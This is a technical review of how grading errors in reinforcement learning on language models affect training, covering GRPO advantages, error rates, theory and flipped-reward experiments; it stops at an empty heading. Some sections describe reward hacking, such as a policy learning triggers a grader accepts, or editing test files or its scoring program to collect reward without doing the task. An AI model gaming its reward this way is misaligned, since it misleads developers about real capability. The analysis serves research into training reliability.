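# How much reward noise reinforcement learning on language models can tolerate

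## How a language model is trained on graded answers, and what a wrong grade does

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by grading its attempts at a task and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make well-graded attempts more likely. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text. The grade usually comes from a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular in 2025 with its R1 model, and most open models that reason at length before answering now depend on it.

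The grades are sometimes wrong. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a set of tests may pass a program that fails on untested inputs. Training pushes the model towards whatever the grader accepts, which is close to what the grader's designers wanted but not identical. Researchers have studied how much the two can differ before training stops helping, but their work is scattered across many papers.

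*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review by two independent researchers, covers 58 studies that measure, analyse, reduce or exploit errors in an automatically computed reward. Gupta and Joshi searched Google Scholar, OpenReview and the main preprint server for work published up to September 2026, and followed the reference lists of four starting papers. For each study they recorded the kind of grader, the origin and direction of its errors, the training set-up and the effect on training. They left out reward models that learn from human preferences, except where those bear on grading errors. The studies differ so much in their models, budgets and reference standards that the review compares only the direction of their results, not the size. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from Alibaba's Qwen family, few go above 32 billion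 parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

### One training step

The language model being trained is usually called the policy. A training step starts with a prompt, such as an algebra problem, which the policy answers several times with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. A group conventionally has eight or sixteen rollouts, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). A grader then gives each rollout a number, its reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 otherwise.

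A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem every rollout may earn it. Older methods dealt with this by training a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the average of its own group. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

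Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how much they differ. The update raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so if a solution with a good idea gets a negative advantage because of a slip in the last line, the update also lowers the probability of the tokens that express the good idea.

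Clipping and a KL penalty keep each training step small, which also limits how much a wrong grade can change the model. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a fixed ratio. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of the model.

### The same group with one wrong grade

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a perfect grader, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero.

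For right-or-wrong rewards, it follows from Bay and Yearick's derivation that if the grader rewards k of the G rollouts, each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +√((G − k)/k) and each of the others gets −√(k/(G − k)). These values depend only on how many rollouts are rewarded, so the effect of a grading mistake is easy to see.

| Eight rollouts | Rewarded | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not | Pushed the wrong way |
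|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, no error | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | none |
| 2 right, one wrong answer accepted | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | the accepted wrong answer, up |
| 2 right, one right answer rejected | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | the rejected right answer, down |
| 0 right, one wrong answer accepted | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | the accepted wrong answer, up |
| 8 right, one right answer rejected | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | the rejected right answer, down |

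A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Here it gets +1.29 instead of −0.58, so training encourages it as much as each of the two right answers. Training still encourages the right answers, though less than without the error, and discourages the other five wrong answers somewhat more. Seven of the eight rollouts still move in the correct direction.

A false negative is a right answer that the grader rejects. In this group, its advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. The other right answer's advantage rises to +2.65, and it is now the only answer the update reinforces. If the two solutions are similar, the error does little harm, because making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too. But if the grader rejected the answer for its unusual format or method, the policy moves away from that format or method.

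Grading errors do more damage when all eight rollouts in a group are right or all eight are wrong. A perfect grader would give the rollouts in such a group equal rewards, so their advantages would all be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. One false positive in an all-wrong group pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer (an advantage of +2.65), with no right answer in the group to counter it. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, where one right answer to an easy problem is marked wrong in an all-right group.

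The division by σ causes much of this. Without it, the one accepted answer in an all-wrong group would have an advantage of +0.875, close to the +0.75 for each right answer in the error-free group. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for other reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the trade-off. Dividing gives extra weight to questions on which the answers barely vary in correctness, but removing the division gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the most useful ones. The division gives a grading error on a hard question the same extra weight as a rare correct answer. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same grade, but this does not help here because a single wrong grade in such a group makes the grades differ, so the group is kept.

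The exact figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for group-relative advantages in general. The numbers above come from dividing by G when computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by G − 1 gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the error-free group.

A grader can also misgrade a whole group of answers at once. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that if the grader reverses all eight verdicts, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. The two right answers then each have an advantage of −1.73, and the six wrong ones each have +0.58.

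### What does the grading, and where it goes wrong

"Grader" covers some quite different things:

- A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the rollout, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. It is fast and seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it has trouble with equivalent wordings.
- Unit tests run the policy's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The reward may be all-or-nothing or the share of tests passed. Plesner and colleagues, who use tests as their error-free standard, note that a finite set of them cannot establish that a program is correct on every input.
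- A reward model is a network that outputs a score for an answer, usually after training on comparisons between answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used one in its own GRPO run.
- A judge is a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. Some judges also see a reference answer, which reduces the task to deciding whether two answers match. A judge without a reference has to work out for itself whether the answer is right.
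- A rubric judge scores an answer against a list of written criteria, which makes it usable for research plans, medical advice and other work with no single correct answer.

Rubric judges differ in how they score answers. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains a model to write research reports, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the reward is a weighted average of those scores. The judge in *PaperGym* (2026) is a frozen copy of the model that training started from. It sees a reference answer as well as the rubric and gives a yes or no on each criterion. Both systems train with GRPO, which rescales the scores by their spread. If eight reports are equally good but the judge's inconsistency makes their scores differ by a hundredth, the resulting advantages are as large as they would be for eight reports that really differ in quality.

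Developers also combine graders. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a hybrid in which a rule-based checker grades every answer first and a judge reviews only the answers it rejects.

Gupta and Joshi locate four places where errors enter. First, the answer key may be wrong or incomplete, in which case even a flawless comparison gives a wrong grade. Second, the extraction step may pick out the wrong piece of text or mishandle its formatting. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four mathematics checkers, reports expressions that a checker accepted alone but rejected when a full stop followed them. Third, the checker, test suite or judge may itself be wrong. One checker in Xin's audit allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejects 1,001 when the key has 1,000, but it accepted every answer that was off by one from 10,000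 upwards. Fourth, a policy that can edit the test files or the program that scores it can collect the reward without doing the task, which a better answer key or judge would not prevent.

### Counting the errors

A grade is an error if it differs from the intended reward, which is the grade an error-free grader would give. The intended reward depends on what the designers want the model to learn. A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning deserves a 1 if they care only about the final answer, but the same grade is a false positive if they want valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi observe.

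Two rates describe the errors of a grader that accepts or rejects answers. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers it rejects. Youden's index J, which is 1 − FPR − FNR, is the share of right answers that earn the reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. Papers on graders often report recall, which is 1 − FNR.

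Two other measures are common and easier to misread. Raw accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Both can change when the policy changes, even if the grader treats right and wrong answers exactly as before. Consider a grader with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 10%, and 1,000 rollouts:

- If half the rollouts are right, the grader accepts 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Its precision is 90%.
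- If 5% are right, it accepts 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones. Its precision is 32%, and two out of three rewards go to wrong answers.

Raw accuracy is 90% in both cases. On the harder set, a grader that rejects everything would have 95% accuracy, but the policy would learn nothing from it because every answer in a group would get the same grade. Plesner and colleagues likewise warn that the difference in precision between two judges in their experiments may come from the policies, because they measured the judges on the outputs of two different policies. In the worked group, a single false positive or a single false negative leaves the grader with seven correct verdicts out of eight, but the two errors produce quite different advantages.

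### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

A training run contains thousands of groups, so the effect of one bad grade depends on whether later bad grades push in the same direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction that most of the later argument uses.

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a clerk copying exam marks into a register makes random errors if he miscopies one entry in fifty, whatever the pupil wrote. The error rates for right and wrong answers can differ, but both stay constant throughout training because nothing the policy does can affect them.

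A systematic error is correlated with some recognisable property of the prompt or the answer. If a marker rejects "180 minutes" because its key has "3 hours" (an example from Huang and colleagues), it will do so every time. The rates of such errors can change during training. If the policy learns to write its answers in hours, these false negatives disappear, although the marker has not improved.

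An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy produces often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a grader might give full marks to any essay with a long bibliography. Under GRPO, the few rollouts that happen to have long bibliographies earn above-average advantages, so later groups contain more of them, and the false positive rate climbs even if the essays don't improve. The policy need not recognize the grader's error for this to happen.

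The frequency condition means that whether an error can be exploited depends on both the grader and the policy. GRPO can only reinforce answers that appear in a group, so a loophole that one model never finds may be easy for another to exploit. The off-by-one error that Xin found is systematic, but to exploit it a policy would have to repeatedly give wrong answers within one part in ten thousand of the right one, which it seems unlikely to learn. A judge that approves any answer with a confident opening sentence is much easier to exploit.

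### Delay, plateau and collapse

To see what errors do to a whole run, one has to follow two curves. The first is the average reward from the grader, which is what training maximises and what the training log displays. The second is the average intended reward, which requires a trustworthy check on the same answers. Egashira and colleagues could plot both because they chose a task with exact answers, long sums of decimal numbers, and inserted the errors themselves. Under a clean grader their two small models went from an intended reward of about 0.2 to about 0.9. They classify noisy runs by comparison with that clean one:

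- Delay: the intended reward stays below the clean run's for most of training but ends up at a similar level.
- Plateau: the intended reward rises, then settles at a clearly lower level than in the clean run.
- Collapse: the intended reward eventually falls, in the worst cases to around the level of guessing.

The advantage formula explains the last two. Suppose the policy has learned a trigger that earns the reward whether or not the answer is right. Soon nearly every rollout contains the trigger, so in nearly every group all the rewards are 1 and the advantages are zero. The policy keeps what it had learned up to then but stops improving, which is a plateau. Collapse can occur when the trigger tends to appear with bad answers. While the trigger is still spreading, rollouts that contain it raise the group average, so a rollout that lacks it and fails falls further below that average. A method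 of solving the problem without the trigger therefore has a negative average advantage if its success rate is modest, and the policy unlearns it.

In both cases the grader's curve can look excellent, because it includes wrong answers that the grader accepted. The difference between a delay and a plateau shows only if training continues for long enough, and a developer with a fixed budget may stop while the noisy run is still behind. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors mostly slow learning, but that they also lower final accuracy under a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

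## Why random errors shrink the training signal without reversing it

When a grader mistakenly accepts one of eight wrong answers in a group, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, as in the earlier table. If the error is random, each of the eight was equally likely to be accepted, so the average advantage of each answer is (2.65 − 7 × 0.38) / 8, which is zero apart from rounding. A single update pushes the policy towards a wrong answer, but over many such groups the pushes cancel.

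When a group also contains right answers, the pushes only partly cancel, because any grader better than chance accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The remaining signal is a perfect grader's signal multiplied by Youden's index J.

### The expected reward

Write r* for the intended reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and r for the grader's reward. The grader accepts a wrong answer with probability FPR and a right one with probability 1 − FNR. Since J = 1 − FPR − FNR, the second probability equals FPR + J, and one formula covers both cases:

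E[r | r*] = FPR + J · r*

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this for RLVR in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Random errors add the same amount, FPR, to every answer's average reward and reduce the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to J.

GRPO then subtracts the group average. If a share s of the group is right, the expected average is FPR + J · s, and the subtraction leaves:

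- J(1 − s) for a right answer
- −J · s for a wrong answer

The FPR term has disappeared, and since a perfect grader would have given right answers 1 − s and wrong answers −s, every expected advantage is the clean one multiplied by J. For example, with two right answers out of eight, the clean values before the division by σ are +0.75 and −0.25. If the FPR and FNR are both 10%, J is 0.8 and the expected values are +0.60 and −0.20. The result holds even if errors within a group tend to occur together, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are independent.

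The sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, right answers gain probability on average, though more slowly than under a perfect grader. If J is zero, as with a grader that tosses a coin or accepts everything, right and wrong answers are rewarded equally often. Individual updates still move the policy, but in no consistent direction. If J is negative, wrong answers are rewarded more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse. Reversing every verdict of such a grader would give a positive J of the same size.

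### Why raw accuracy is a poor guide

On hard problems, raw accuracy can rank graders in the wrong order. The table returns to the case in which the policy is right 5% of the time and adds two more graders:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Raw accuracy | Rewards that go to right answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95% | no rewards | 0 |
| 5% | 5% | 90.5% | 5% | 0 |
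| 1% | 3% | 92.2% | 1.7% | −0.02 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 32% | 0.8 |

The grader in the last row has the lowest accuracy of the four, but it is the only one where training on it can improve the model. Training on the grader in the third row would slowly make the model worse, even though that grader is 92.2% accurate.

A policy can learn even when two out of three rewards go to wrong answers, because those rewards are spread over nineteen wrong answers for every right one. A right answer has a 90% chance of a reward, compared with 10% for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.14, so before dividing by σ, the expected advantage is +0.76 for a right answer and −0.04 for a wrong one. Without noise, these would be +0.95 and −0.05.

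J determines accuracy only when the policy is right half the time, in which case accuracy is (1 + J) / 2. On harder problems, where a right answer is most valuable, accuracy depends almost entirely on the FPR, so a grader can reject nearly every right answer and lose little accuracy.

### Earlier theory of wrong rewards

Research on imperfect rewards predates language-model training. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents that observe a reward different from the true one. It separates ordinary noise, which averages out, from corruption, which may not. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

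If there is no limit on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can be sure of doing well. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which every true reward is reversed (a state worth 0.9 is now worth 0.1) and the corruption is changed so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and behavior that earns high true reward in one earns low true reward in the other. Any agent's worst-case shortfall from the best possible agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

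For right-or-wrong grades, keeping the grades but swapping which answers are truly right turns J into −J. The grades alone therefore cannot show whether a grader is informative or misleading by the same amount. Assuming that J is positive rules out the misleading case, but this assumption needs evidence from outside training, such as a sample of answers that people have checked.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, showed that learning is possible under a narrower assumption. In their model, each true reward produces an observed reward at random, with fixed probabilities listed in a table called a confusion matrix. For two reward levels, the determinant of this matrix is J. They proved that Q-learning, an older method that estimates the value of each action, still finds the best policy if the algorithm first uses the matrix to correct the observed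 rewards. They point out that this does not contradict Everitt and colleagues, whose result covers any kind of corruption.

### The cost in samples

A smaller signal takes more rollouts to detect. The following estimate is a calculation and no one has measured it in language-model training. Suppose each rollout contributes a signal of size J plus random variation with standard deviation v. Averaging N rollouts keeps the signal at J but reduces the variation to v / √N, so the ratio of signal to variation is J√N / v. To reach the ratio that a perfect grader achieves with N₀ rollouts, an imperfect one needs

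N = N₀ / J²

Compared with J = 1, training takes about 1.6 times as many rollouts at J = 0.8, four times as many at J = 0.5, 25 times at J = 0.2 and 100 times at J = 0.1. The number rises faster as J falls, so raising J from 0.2 to 0.4 saves far more rollouts than raising it from 0.8 to 1.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The error rates are the same for every prompt and answer, and errors on different rollouts are independent.
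- Sampling luck is what limits learning.
- The variation v is the same with and without grading errors.
- The update uses the reward minus the group average, without division by σ, clipping or a KL penalty.
- Training can continue for as long as it needs to.

The assumption about v is doubtful on hard problems. In the 5% example, the grader with J = 0.8 raises the variance of the rewards from 0.048 to 0.12 because it rewards many more rollouts. If the variation in the update grows in proportion, training needs about four times as many rollouts, compared with 1.6 times under the simple formula.

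Wang and colleagues proved that a phased version of Q-learning needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples with corrected rewards as with true rewards. This supports the estimate's 1/J² scaling, but the bound is an upper limit for a different algorithm, and nobody has shown that GRPO scales the same way.

### A model of the whole run

The calculations so far concern one update. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether noise over a whole run changes only the rate of learning or also the final result.

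The paper models training on a single prompt. A policy can produce a huge number of texts in response, but most belong to a few recurring approaches, which the paper calls reasoning modes. For an equation, one mode might be factoring and another might be using the quadratic formula with a sign error. The paper treats each mode as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and training shifts probability between the arms.

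Let p be the total probability of the wrong modes, so that 1 − p is the policy's accuracy on the prompt. If the steps are small and sampling luck averages out, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · [p(1 − p)]² · C

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. C is positive and at most 2, and it is smaller when the policy spreads its probability over many modes. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p falls or rises. Accuracy on the prompt rises towards 100% if J is above zero and falls towards zero if J is below zero. Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

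The factor [p(1 − p)]² makes progress slow when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If the policy never produces a right answer, p stays at 1 however good the grader is. In the model, when J is positive, the initially most common right mode eventually displaces the other right modes, so the policy ends up with one way of solving the problem. Noise slows this loss of variety but does not prevent it.

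Rad and colleagues estimate that a run with J = 0.5 needs about 1/J, or two, times as many steps, while the estimate above is that it needs four times as many samples. The two estimates are compatible because the equation for p leaves out random variation from sampling. Doubling the steps also doubles the accumulated random variance, and removing the excess takes twice as many rollouts per step, so the run needs four times as many samples in total.

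### What the division by σ changes

GRPO rescales the rewards in each group by dividing by σ, but this does not undo the shrinkage because σ measures the total spread of the grades, including the part that errors cause. In large groups, the gap between the expected advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ, and noise affects both J and σ.

For the grader with an FPR and an FNR of 10% each, the effect depends on the difficulty of the prompt. If the policy is right half the time, σ is 0.5 with or without the errors, and the signal is 80% of the clean one. If the policy is right 5% of the time, the errors raise σ from 0.22 to 0.35, and the signal in very large groups is only half the clean one. For groups of eight, averaging the advantages over all possible groups gives about 72%. Gupta and Joshi therefore describe the scaling by J as exact only for advantages that subtract the mean without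 dividing. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proposes a correction that undoes the scaling exactly for Dr. GRPO. An exact correction for GRPO would also need the standard deviation of the clean rewards, which the method can only estimate.

Dividing by σ also weakens the claim that noise only slows training by a constant factor. Late in a clean run, nearly all rewards are 1, so σ is tiny and dividing by it enlarges the remaining signal. According to Rad and colleagues, the policy's error rate then falls as 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the grader rejects some right answers, the rewards vary even when every answer is right, so σ stays well above zero and the error rate falls only as 1/t. Late in training, cutting the error rate by a factor of 100 takes 10 times as many steps with a clean grader and 100 times as many with one that rejects some right answers. The model still reaches full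 accuracy eventually, but the delay grows as it gets closer.

### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python. They used 10,239 training problems with unit tests and held back another 594 for validation. They treated the test result as the truth, then reversed it at random, with separate probabilities for right and wrong programs. They used eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

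| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model improved in every setting with J above zero, even when the grader accepted 70% of wrong programs. It barely changed at J = 0 and got much worse at J = −0.1.

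The experiment gives good evidence about the direction of learning and much weaker evidence about the final result. All the noisy runs finished behind the clean one, but 1,410 steps are too few to show whether the noise only delayed learning or made it level off lower. The paper takes no position on where longer runs would end.

At J = 0.3, the grader with only false negatives did better than the one with only false positives. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their result on late training, but that result favours the grader with only false positives, since the faster 1/t² decline requires an FNR of zero. The likelier explanation is that early in training, when most programs are wrong, a high FPR makes the rewards vary much more, and dividing by the larger σ shrinks the advantages. Suppose the policy is right 12.8% of the time on every problem. In groups of eight, the expected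 gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is then 2.26 with clean grades, 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives. This calculation is rough, since real problems differ in difficulty, but it ranks the two graders in the same order as the experiment. False positives are therefore somewhat worse than false negatives at the same J when the problems are hard, even if the errors are random.

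The policy at J = −0.1 collapsed faster than the theory predicts. With J so close to zero, it should have declined more slowly than the policies at J = 0.3 improved, but it lost almost all its ability in the time they took to gain two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model began to write longer answers, which the training software cut off and gave a reward of zero. That would add false negatives and push J further down. It would also make part of the error depend on answer length instead of being random.

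### With a KL penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy

The claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged applies only to training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, training settles where the effects of the penalty and the reward balance. The reward's effect depends on J, and when J is positive, accuracy settles somewhere between the reference model's accuracy and 100%.

With a penalty, accuracy levels off below 100% even when the grader is perfect, and it levels off lower when the grader is noisy. Suppose a reference model is right 20% of the time on a prompt with one right and one wrong mode, and the penalty is set so that a perfect grader would bring accuracy to 63%. At the same penalty, the equation of Rad and colleagues gives a final accuracy of about 45% for a grader whose FPR and FNR are both 20%. More training would not close this gap, but a weaker penalty would if J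 is positive. If J is negative, the penalty helps by keeping accuracy from falling to zero.

This part of the paper is theory only, since all the reported runs had the penalty switched off.

### How well the assumptions hold

The most important assumption is that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the answer is right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real graders violate it, for instance when a stock phrase makes a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. In that case they treat FPR and FNR as effective averages, and their correction leaves some bias. If a policy can learn to produce the phrase, it can exploit the error, and the pushes no longer cancel.

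Error rates also vary with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%, which is an FPR of 83%. At that rate, J is above zero only if the FNR is below 17%. A useful grader could therefore become useless during training without changing at all.

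GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the effect of reward errors depends on J for each prompt, not on the average across prompts. If J is 0.8 on nine-tenths of the prompts and −0.2 on the rest, the average is 0.7, but the rewards favour wrong answers on a tenth of the prompts.

Errors within a group also tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between the grading failures on eight answers to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of this. The correlation leaves the average signal at J times the clean one, as long as each verdict still depends only on correctness. It also changes the random variation, sometimes for the better. If a grader reverses all its verdicts on a group of eight wrong answers, the rewards are still equal and the group contributes nothing. Independent errors would have made the rewards differ and produced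 an update from noise alone.

Rad and colleagues show that clipping makes no difference in their model, but only because they assume steps too small to trigger it. In practice, clipping seems to protect against noise. The experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* used a KL penalty, no clipping and a fixed number of passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points in that set-up. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. Large losses are consistent with the theory here, because the KL penalty lowers the final accuracy and the fixed number of passes ends a slowed run before it has finished learning.

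Tolerance to noise also depends on the model being trained, which J does not take into account. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a Qwen model still learned well with the rewards on 40% of questions flipped, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. J was 0.2 for the Qwen model and 0.4 for the Llama model, so the theory would have predicted the opposite order.

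## Experiments that flip a known share of rewards

Researchers measure how much noise a training run can tolerate by flipping a known share of the verdicts from a grader they trust. Rad and colleagues decided separately for each program whether to flip its verdict. Other experiments flip all the verdicts on a question together, which does less harm under GRPO at the same error rate.

### Whole questions flipped in mathematics

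Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with four rollouts each. For a randomly chosen share of the problems, they swapped 1 and 0 in the rewards of all four rollouts. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) with no KL penalty. PPO is an older method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, whereas GRPO uses a group average.

The model began at about 5% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions. At 50%, where the rewards are unrelated to correctness, training collapsed. On two harder tests, the scores fluctuated so much that the run with 20% flips peaked above the clean one.

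The small loss with 40% of rewards flipped is surprising. J is 0.2 at that rate, so by the 1/J² estimate the run should have needed 25 times as many rollouts as the clean run. But it levelled off within 150 steps, as the clean run did, so sampling noise probably didn't limit learning.

A second experiment suggests that a model can improve when it is rewarded only for using phrases common in good solutions, with no check on its answers. Lv and colleagues listed 40 such phrases, including "we know that", and gave the model a reward of 0.025 for each one, less a penalty for repetition. The model's score still peaked at 70.21%. It then declined because the model kept re-examining its work until it ran out of space for a final answer.

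So a reward that never checked an answer produced about 65 of the 71 points that clean training gained. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned most of the mathematics in pre-training, and that reinforcement learning mainly brought out a way of reasoning that uses it. If that is right, MATH-500 is a lenient test of noise tolerance for this model. The run with 40% of rewards flipped finished 3.8 points below the clean run, and the run with the phrase reward finished 5.6 points below it. The 40% result therefore looks much less impressive next to the phrase reward's score than next to the starting score of 5%. The model still needs a reward that favors better responses on average, and flipping 50% of the rewards removes that preference.

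Qwen2.5-3B also withstood having 40% of rewards flipped but converged more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B was far behind the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when 30% were flipped. Lv and colleagues therefore limit their claim to models that already reason well. They report no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of Llama's collapse was due to the flips and how much to an unstable run.

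Lv and colleagues also tested open-ended questions, varying the error rate by using reward models from different stages of training. GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net advantage of 4 percentage points over one trained with a 75%-accurate model and 25 points over one trained with a 65%-accurate model. The 65%-accurate model's scores also bunched around 0.5, with about a third of the variance of the best model's scores, so they could not separate the effect of its errors from that of its narrow range.

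### Whole groups flipped in programming

Plesner and colleagues ran the most thoroughly repeated test. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and evaluated it on another 90. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that the program passes. In the main experiment, they gave each group of 16 rollouts the same probability p of having all its test results flipped, and redrew the flips whenever a problem was repeated. They used clipping but no KL penalty.

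The model's average reward on the evaluation problems, scored with the real tests, was 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with clean rewards. The table shows the change from the clean result, averaged over two evaluations near the end of training.

| Groups flipped | J | Runs | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
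| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At noise rates up to 20%, the average loss is less than 1.1 points, the value of one of the 90 problems. But the intervals are several times wider than the losses, so the data are consistent with a real loss of almost 3 points at 20%. The intervals also cover only variation between training runs, since every run used the same 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues state that their estimates do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

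Scores clearly fall when 40% of rewards are flipped. At 50%, the four runs ended so far apart that the interval extends beyond the range of possible scores, and their average score of 0.355 is below the untrained model's.

The noise mostly made the model less reliable. With 40% of rewards flipped, its best chance of passing all three tests on the first attempt was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% after clean training. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4% in both cases. These figures come from two runs per setting.

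In a smaller check on graduate-level science questions, clean training raised the score from 0.540 to 0.600, and training with 30% of rewards flipped raised it to 0.603. This is weak evidence that the result carries over to other subjects, because each setting had only one run and clean training added only six points.

### Why whole-group flips do little harm

A whole-group flip only changes the sign of each advantage. If A is the clean advantage, the update uses A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p, so the expected advantage is

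(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

The FPR and FNR are both p here, so J = 1 − 2p. The scaling by J is exact in this case, even with the division by σ, because the flip doesn't change σ.

Repeated passes over the data also help average out the flips. At 48 problems per step, a run of 260 steps goes through the 374 training problems about 33 times. With fresh flips each time, the chance that a given problem is reversed in most of its 33 appearances is close to zero at p = 20%, still under 1% at 30%, and about 12% at 40%. These probabilities are calculated, not measured in the experiment, but they fit the sharp drop between 30% and 40%. The drop also fits the 1/J² estimate, under which a run needs about six times as many rollouts at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%.

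One complication is that Plesner and colleagues flipped the test results but left intact a penalty of −0.25 for any answer without a code block. Early in training the model often ran out of space before it produced any code, so it learned something useful from this penalty however noisy the other rewards were. The researchers say they cannot fully separate gains in formatting from gains in programming.

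The second is clipping, which slows the policy down and also undoes some of the movement that contradictory rewards cause. Suppose the same answer gets an advantage of +1 in one update and −1 in another. Within the clipping range, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average. But once the probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping removes the upward push and keeps the downward one, which pulls the policy back towards its state at the start of the step.

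### The same error rate, spread differently

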